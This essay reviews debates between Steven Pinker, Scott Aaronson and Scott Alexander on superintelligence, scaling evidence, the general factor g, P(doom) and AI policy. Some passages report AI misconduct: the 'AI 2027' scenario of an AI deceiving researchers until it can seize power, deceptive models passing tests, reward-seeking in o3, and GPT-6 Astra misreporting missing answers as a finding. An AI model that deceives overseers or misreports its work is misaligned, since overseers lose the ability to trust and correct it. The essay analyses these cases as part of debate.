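### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence either, but he offered an example that nearly everyone would call superintelligent, an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. If thinking is information processing, as Pinker believes, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the simulation faster. Given the physics of 1904, the AI would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein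 took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is under four days.) Aaronson then added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves.

He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He meant the example to prove only that superintelligence is possible in principle. Engineers, rather than philosophers, would then have to find out whether anyone can build it. He said one could accept the whole argument and still think superintelligence is thousands of years away.

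Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He thought Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics, and noted that in the 1950s Einstein believed only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would just give such advice sooner. This shows that the fast Einstein would not be good at everything, but Aaronson's example included other people for the other subjects. A machine that produced relativity in an afternoon would also be extraordinary regardless of its political views.

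Pinker's other two replies were better. One was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant speed-up hardly helps. He gave no figures, but if each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a searcher working a thousand times faster (roughly 2¹⁰) can cover theories only about 10 bits longer in the same time. If the slow searcher gets through everything up to 40 bits, the fast one gets to about 50, and neither gets close to a correct theory that takes 200 bits to write down.

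Pinker also repeated his point from 2019 that research has to wait for events in the physical world. If a hypothetical project needed a year of thinking and a year of waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster would cut the first year to about nine hours but leave the second unchanged, so the project would go only about twice as fast. If waiting took up a tenth of the original time instead of half, the project would go nearly ten times as fast.

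Aaronson called the argument about search a "switcheroo". In his thought experiment, he had first assumed an AI as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and only then sped it up. His reply completely answers the calculation about bits, which applies to someone who tries every theory in turn, as Einstein didn't and a simulation of him wouldn't.

In the comments, Davis imagined a stick-in-the-mud scientist of 1910 who rejected atoms, Darwin and relativity. At a thousand times the speed, he wrote, this scientist would presumably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein would produce his great papers within days, but doubted that anyone could know how much more would follow. Aaronson had allowed that Einstein might have achieved little more in another thousand years, though he considered this a radical position and not a sensible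 default. Davis's doubt seems reasonable for a single Einstein, but less convincing for a large and varied group of fast thinkers who can criticise each other's work.

Waiting for experiments slows some fields more than others. Thinking faster would not shorten a ten-year drug trial. But one commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theories Einstein built on for special relativity were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years earlier without new experiments.

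AI research now provides a partial test. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. The match with the twofold figure above is a coincidence, because METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against Pinker's reply in a field where the experiments run on computers. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

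### February 2020 and March 2020

Aaronson thought he and Pinker agreed about many of the facts, and he explained their different tones by comparing two months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In "February 2020 mode", a serious person sees that a simple extrapolation leads to an absurd conclusion and looks for the mistake in it. In "March 2020 mode", the same person realises that the extrapolation was right and asks why nobody prepared earlier. Aaronson placed himself at about 26 February. He granted that February mode is often the better one, as with the Y2K bug and the many outbreaks that fizzle out.

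Pinker objected that an exponential increase in infections is a poor analogy for an exponential increase in intelligence. He had a point, since epidemiologists know why infections multiply and nobody has a comparable law for AI. But Aaronson was describing how people respond to a trend they don't yet understand, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how far along the trend AI is.

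Pinker worried that vague ideas about intelligence would lead clever people to focus on the wrong dangers. He would rather they worked on mass unemployment, unfair automated decisions and deception, and he expected each to need its own policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. Aaronson replied in the comments, accepting Pinker's view of AIs as gadgets for the sake of argument. He imagined that every AI had one narrow goal, such as making a hit romantic comedy, but beat the best humans at it. People would then depend on machines for everything important and live in something like "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". Aaronson considered that reason enough to study how to keep such systems under control, even if none of them was ever general.

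### The general factor and Superman

The second round began with a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin. Pinker has long defended *g*, the general statistical factor that summarises how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real in humans, it shouldn't make sense to imagine much more of it. Aaronson passed the question on to Pinker and published the answer that July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022).

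Pinker answered that *g* is useful for studying differences between people but "completely irrelevant to AI". People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single weighted sum of the scores, *g*, captures much of the variation. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a supervehicle by extrapolating it. He added that simple programs could beat people at several parts of an IQ test by the 1970s, but that this didn't help anyone build self-driving cars.

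He was right that a high IQ score means little for a machine. The correlations come from human beings, who all have the same kind of brain, and a program that repeats long strings of digits need not be good at anything else. But this doesn't rule out a machine that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a machine wouldn't need to have *g* at all. (Alexander went back to the subject in 2026.)

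Pinker then compared superintelligence to Superman. Anyone can imagine a being that flies, has X-ray vision and is enormously strong, and would recognise one on sight, but no single physiology provides all of those powers. Instead we have aeroplanes and X-ray machines, which work in different ways. He said that superintelligence, likewise, was not "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable".

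Aaronson noticed that this changed the claim. He called a thing coherent if we could recognise it when we saw it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. Pinker now seemed to accept that people could recognise superintelligence and to deny only that it could exist. Whether it could exist is a question about biology and technology, and Aaronson thought the biology favoured him. The width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy kept the human brain small, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory, so there is little reason to think it is close to the best that physics allows.

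In further replies, which Aaronson posted in the comments, Pinker turned to costs and incentives. People in the 1960s expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, he argued, but nobody makes them because they would be very hard to build and not much use. Although driving is a simple goal with few controls, and huge sums have gone into automating it, he thought that machines better than human drivers were still "years if not decades away". Automating "everything", he said, would multiply that effort by all the tasks involved. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, ordering food and doing sums, and can't see why anyone would combine such different abilities. The sceptic would have been right that such a device was hard to build, but the computer now does all of these things.

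Pinker's case is more convincing as a warning that superintelligence would be hard to build than as a claim that the concept is incoherent. The argument about difficulty depends on how fast AI improves and how widely its skills extend across tasks, both of which are easier to judge now than in 2022.

### How Pinker's predictions turned out

Pinker's predictions in these exchanges were mostly passing remarks rather than formal forecasts. He wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each scaled-up model would avoid its predecessor's blunders. He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He gave an example in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* in February 2023. He had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., and it answered that nobody had specified this.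 Pinker thought this was because it had not been trained on any text that spelled the point out.

Later models answer such questions easily, so Pinker's doubt was misplaced. In his defence, developers also trained the models with human feedback and reinforcement learning as they scaled them up, so it is hard to say what scaling alone would have achieved. But the models improved without a return to the explicit databases of knowledge he had suggested as an alternative.

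In June 2022 Pinker also wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. This was roughly true at the time, but he attributed it to the inability of a program built to continue text to handle intentions. People now use language models for all three tasks. Pinker himself suggested in the Gazette interview that they might save people a lawyer's fee for a will or divorce agreement.

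In the June essay, Pinker admitted that these models had refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do, though he denied that this put them on "a path toward omniscience and omnipotence". *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces Aaronson's admission that he too had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". Aaronson had once thought the idea that enough computing power would bring human-level AI was one of the stupidest he had ever heard. The surprise made him more worried about AI, while Pinker kept his view of the risk. Pinker is right that an impressive chatbot is not a step towards omniscience, but since his intuitions failed about these models, he has reason to be less sure about the next generation.

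When the Gazette asked about exponentially better models, Pinker replied, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." The best evidence against him is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that METR's time horizon, measured largely on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Steady doubling is exponential growth, so Pinker was wrong on this measure. The trend also looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

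However, "exponentially" only makes sense relative to a scale, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no good one. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating, but nobody can say that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. The doubling therefore describes task length rather than intelligence. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Pinker's assurance in 2015 that slow progress would leave plenty of time for feedback.

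Results on less tidy work fit Pinker's view better. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, whom Pinker had quoted on chip factories, compares the forecasts with companies' records of their own work. He calculates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

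In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average and Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. This gap is a strong example of Pinker's point that a single number can hide what a system can do.

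The models also still make the forehead-slapping blunders he said would never quite disappear. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra gave other models so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

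Pinker told the Gazette that we have, "and probably always will have", devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. We still have such devices in December 2026, but whether we always will is more doubtful, because the gaps are closing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The best result has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, though that still means failing about five projects in six.

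None of this affects Pinker's point about how people learn language, a scientific question he had kept separate from the engineering one. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words. Pinker calculated that a person hearing three words a second for eight hours a day would need 15,000 years to take in that many. A three-year-old who had heard speech at that rate since birth would have heard about 95 million words, roughly a five-thousandth of the total, and already talks fairly well. Children also need to interact with people. Hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up spoken language from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from text alone. And the output of a half-trained model is nothing like baby talk. Better models show that a machine can learn to use language from an enormous amount of text, but not that it learns the way a child does.

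## The 2026 open letters between Pinker and Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 he expected scaling to fix GPT-3's mistakes. He also co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone. Some of Pinker's social media posts frustrated Alexander, and on 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate.

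Six days later, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine Quillette, and offered his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker replied on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and four days later appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast. In the notes to the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), Shermer asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Pinker had answers to all of these questions in 2018, so much of the 2026 dispute was about whether eight years of progress had undermined them.

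### The challenge and the quarrel behind it

Pinker turned down the debate because he thinks debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward whoever has the better put-down. He had taken part in only one, and didn't find it edifying. Alexander agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, but had wanted one anyway because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence but denied the charge. He wrote that he admired Alexander immensely and had never criticised him or called him names. He still thought most of the doom scenarios preposterous, and asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on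 a person.

That is a sound distinction, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. His old remark about alpha-male psychology explains a belief by the kind of people who hold it. In 2023 he also wrote that many of the people who worry about AI belong to parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, and that the groups share a bad habit of thought. Neither remark mentions Alexander, but he belongs to the group Pinker was describing and had some reason to feel included.

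### Whether intelligence is one thing

Pinker's first argument in the letter, which Alexander quotes in full, is about what intelligence is. Pinker says doomers treat it as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and ends in "perfect omniscience". He disagrees, repeating his view that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn by observation and experiment.

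Alexander thinks his argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he argues, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will pass the human level. He reminds Pinker how often Pinker has doubted the next step. GPT-3 failed at simple sums, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

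The plateau of an S-shaped curve is hard to locate early because steady progress is compatible with very different ceilings. Suppose that ability *A* grows at the relative rate *k*(1 − *A*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. When *A* is 5, the growth rate is 0.95*k* with a ceiling of 100 and 0.995*k* with a ceiling of 1,000. Nobody could tell these apart in noisy data. The difference becomes obvious only later, for example when *A* is 50 and the rates are 0.5*k* and 0.95*k*.

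This counts against anyone who is confident that progress will soon stop, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is above the human level, which Alexander also needs to show. He has evidence for that in mathematics, because a model that solves a problem no human had solved is clearly not limited to below the human level. There is much less evidence for skills such as running a company or winning a war.

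Alexander's other argument concerns *g*, which Pinker had called irrelevant to AI because it describes differences between people. Alexander replies that the same pattern appears elsewhere. Psychologists have found something like *g* in rats, and he cites work by Reader, Hager and Laland on primates and by MacLean and colleagues on a range of species, including birds. He suggests the factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons. The pattern also appears across generations of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

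However, any set of things that all improve over time will correlate across generations and show a strong common factor. Cars built in 2020 have better engines, brakes and sound systems than cars built in 1980, even though different engineers improved each of them separately. Alexander's stronger evidence is that models acquire skills nobody specifically trained them in. Improving a car's engine doesn't improve its brakes, but if one training process improves translation, poetry and forecasting together, those skills must draw on something they share.

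Pinker could accept all this and still correctly call the result a mechanism. A large network may well contain thousands of gadgets. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on what is inside the network, as long as the same recipe keeps producing better gadgets for most of the things people do. To rebut it, Pinker would have to show that some important skills don't improve with the recipe. Physical work is currently the best candidate, since models are far worse at it than at software or mathematics. Pinker's point about observation helps him less, because Alexander's argument, like Russell's, doesn't require the machine to be omniscient.

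A more promising argument for Pinker's side came up in 2023. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, by the political writer Richard Hanania, reproduces an email discussion he had with Pinker after publishing an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns diminish, each gain in intelligence adds less power than the last. Weather forecasting shows how that could happen. If forecast errors double every two days, halving the error in the first measurements extends a useful forecast by only two days, and making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends it by about twenty. A superintelligence trying to steer a society over decades might face the same kind of limit. But its human opponents would face it too, and predicting slightly further ahead than they can may be enough to win a contest.

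### Unintended goals, and machines that need people

The two men also disagree about how a machine could become a threat. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire by the writer Hollis Robbins that scores the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Some evidence now supports this, including the reward-seeking that researchers measured in unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3. In Robbins's account, Pinker offers the reassurance that the machines rely on chips and electricity that people produce, and Alexander replies that people will hand over the power themselves.

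This is a newer version of Pinker's "brain in a vat", and "AI 2027" describes one way it could fail. In the ending that Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay, the AI waits until researchers appear to have solved the alignment problem. It brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and an enormous stock market boom. Then it spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It releases its biological weapons only in mid-2030, once it has its own industry and no longer needs human workers.

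No AI can yet run mines, power stations and chip factories without people, so Pinker's reassurance holds for now. It would gradually weaken as companies automated each of these, which they would have good commercial reasons to do. People could still stop the process, but in the story they see no reason to, because everything is going well.

That feature also makes the story hard to test. If an honest machine and a deceptive one would both pass every test, a pass is no evidence either way. Pinker could fairly object that policy shouldn't rest on a suspicion that no amount of good behaviour can reduce. But the first deceptive models would probably be clumsy. If one test in ten exposes such a model, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty independent tests. A long clean record from today's models would therefore be evidence for Pinker's side. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's models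 broke into real computer systems in 2026, but the company found no attempt to conceal the break-ins.

The argument now also covers whether machines can suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for their suffering "depraved", while Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside a model and compares the doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Such a vector is a direction in the network's internal activity that is associated with a concept. Any model that writes well about pain probably has one, so it is weak evidence of feeling. The surgeon comparison is more useful as a warning against confidently denying that machines suffer. Neither point much affects the risk of extinction, since a machine could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything.

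### What a probability of doom can mean

P(doom) is the usual name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. The two figures come from separate blog posts, so the range may partly reflect a change in Alexander's view. Robbins quotes Pinker dismissing such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker made a milder version of this complaint in 2018, when he said that they only reflect somebody's confidence.

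He is right about the decimal points. Nobody has a method that can tell a 20% risk of extinction from a 33% one, because there is no set of similar civilisations in which to count extinctions. Nobody could check the estimate afterwards either, because survival would be consistent with a 25% forecast and extinction would leave nobody to check it.

But people often give probabilities for one-off events, and Pinker does it himself when he jokes that Alexander's doomsday is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He takes Rubio's chances from the betting site Polymarket. That figure is more credible than a P(doom) because traders have staked money on it and the outcome will be known. Forecasters can also build a record on questions of this sort. If someone gives a probability of 25% to each of 400 unrelated events, about 100 of them should happen. A good record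 on elections and wars is only a weak reason to listen to someone about AI, because the questions are so different.

An unverifiable probability can still help with a decision. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction and cost the equivalent of 0.1% of the loss from extinction, counting only people alive today. If the risk is *p*, the measure lowers it by *p*/2, so it is worth having whenever *p* is greater than 0.2%. The measure is therefore worth having whether the risk is 33%, 20% or 2%. To reject it on grounds of risk alone, Pinker would have to defend a number below 0.2%. Governments would still have to decide even if he refused to give a number. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the measure halves the risk, because people know even less about how much a particular policy would lower P(doom) than about P(doom) itself.

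Alexander's estimate is not eccentric. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), he cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Pinker could answer that a survey of researchers' moods doesn't measure the risk, and that people who build AI have no special skill in predicting what happens to societies. Still, the survey makes it hard to attribute the fear to one small community whose members have convinced each other.

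Pinker made more or less the same diagnosis in his exchange with Hanania. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted with approval, he complained that discussions of the threat had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI" and the history of technology. He wrote that participants start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

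The objection is partly right, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 33%. With ten such steps it falls to 11%. People can miss this because each added detail makes a story more vivid, and so more convincing, even though it makes the story less likely. But five fairly likely steps are enough to give Alexander's higher figure, so the objection works only if Pinker can show that the argument needs more steps or that particular steps are weak. There may also be more than one route to disaster. Two independent routes with a probability of 11% each give a total of about 20%, though real routes would probably share some steps, which would lower the total.

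Pinker's reassurance also holds only if early failures give fair warning of later ones, companies learn from them in time, and no careless developer spoils the result. The useful disagreement is about the individual steps in each argument, many of which can be tested. In his September letter, Pinker suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but he and Alexander could bet on how soon a robot will run a factory line unaided, or on whether the next generation of models will deceive its testers.

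Pinker is less careful about the date of the predicted catastrophe. After observing that Alexander has given no date for extinction, Pinker adds that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the most likely year according to "AI 2027". That was its most likely year for AGI, and the passage he quotes from the scenario puts the killing in mid-2030. The most likely single year can also come well before the median, the date by which a forecaster gives an event even odds of happening, if there is a good chance of long delays. Pinker does mention that the median forecasts were later, but a reader could easily conclude that "AI 2027" predicted the end of the world within weeks.

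### Safety without doom

Pinker promises in the subtitle of his November essay to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He made a similar distinction with Russell in 2020, when he praised engineers for anticipating failures but objected to the word "existential". Much practical work addresses both concerns. For example, a company that stops its models from breaking into other people's computers prevents an ordinary crime and also learns how to control a more capable system.

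Pinker and Alexander agree more on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and he sees two possible futures: either alignment research proves adequate, or there is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. His opposition to a ban therefore seems to depend on whether the research succeeds.

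Liability suits the kinds of harm that Pinker expects because it makes companies pay for their mistakes without requiring officials to predict them. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, while the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap for large accidents, but not for extinction, since no court would be left to order the payment.

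Limits on computing power would apply before anything went wrong, but they would hold back useful systems along with dangerous ones. They also make most sense if Alexander is right that more computing power raises all of a model's abilities, including the dangerous ones. If Pinker is right that intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a limit could hold back a large, harmless model and allow a small one trained to hack into banks.
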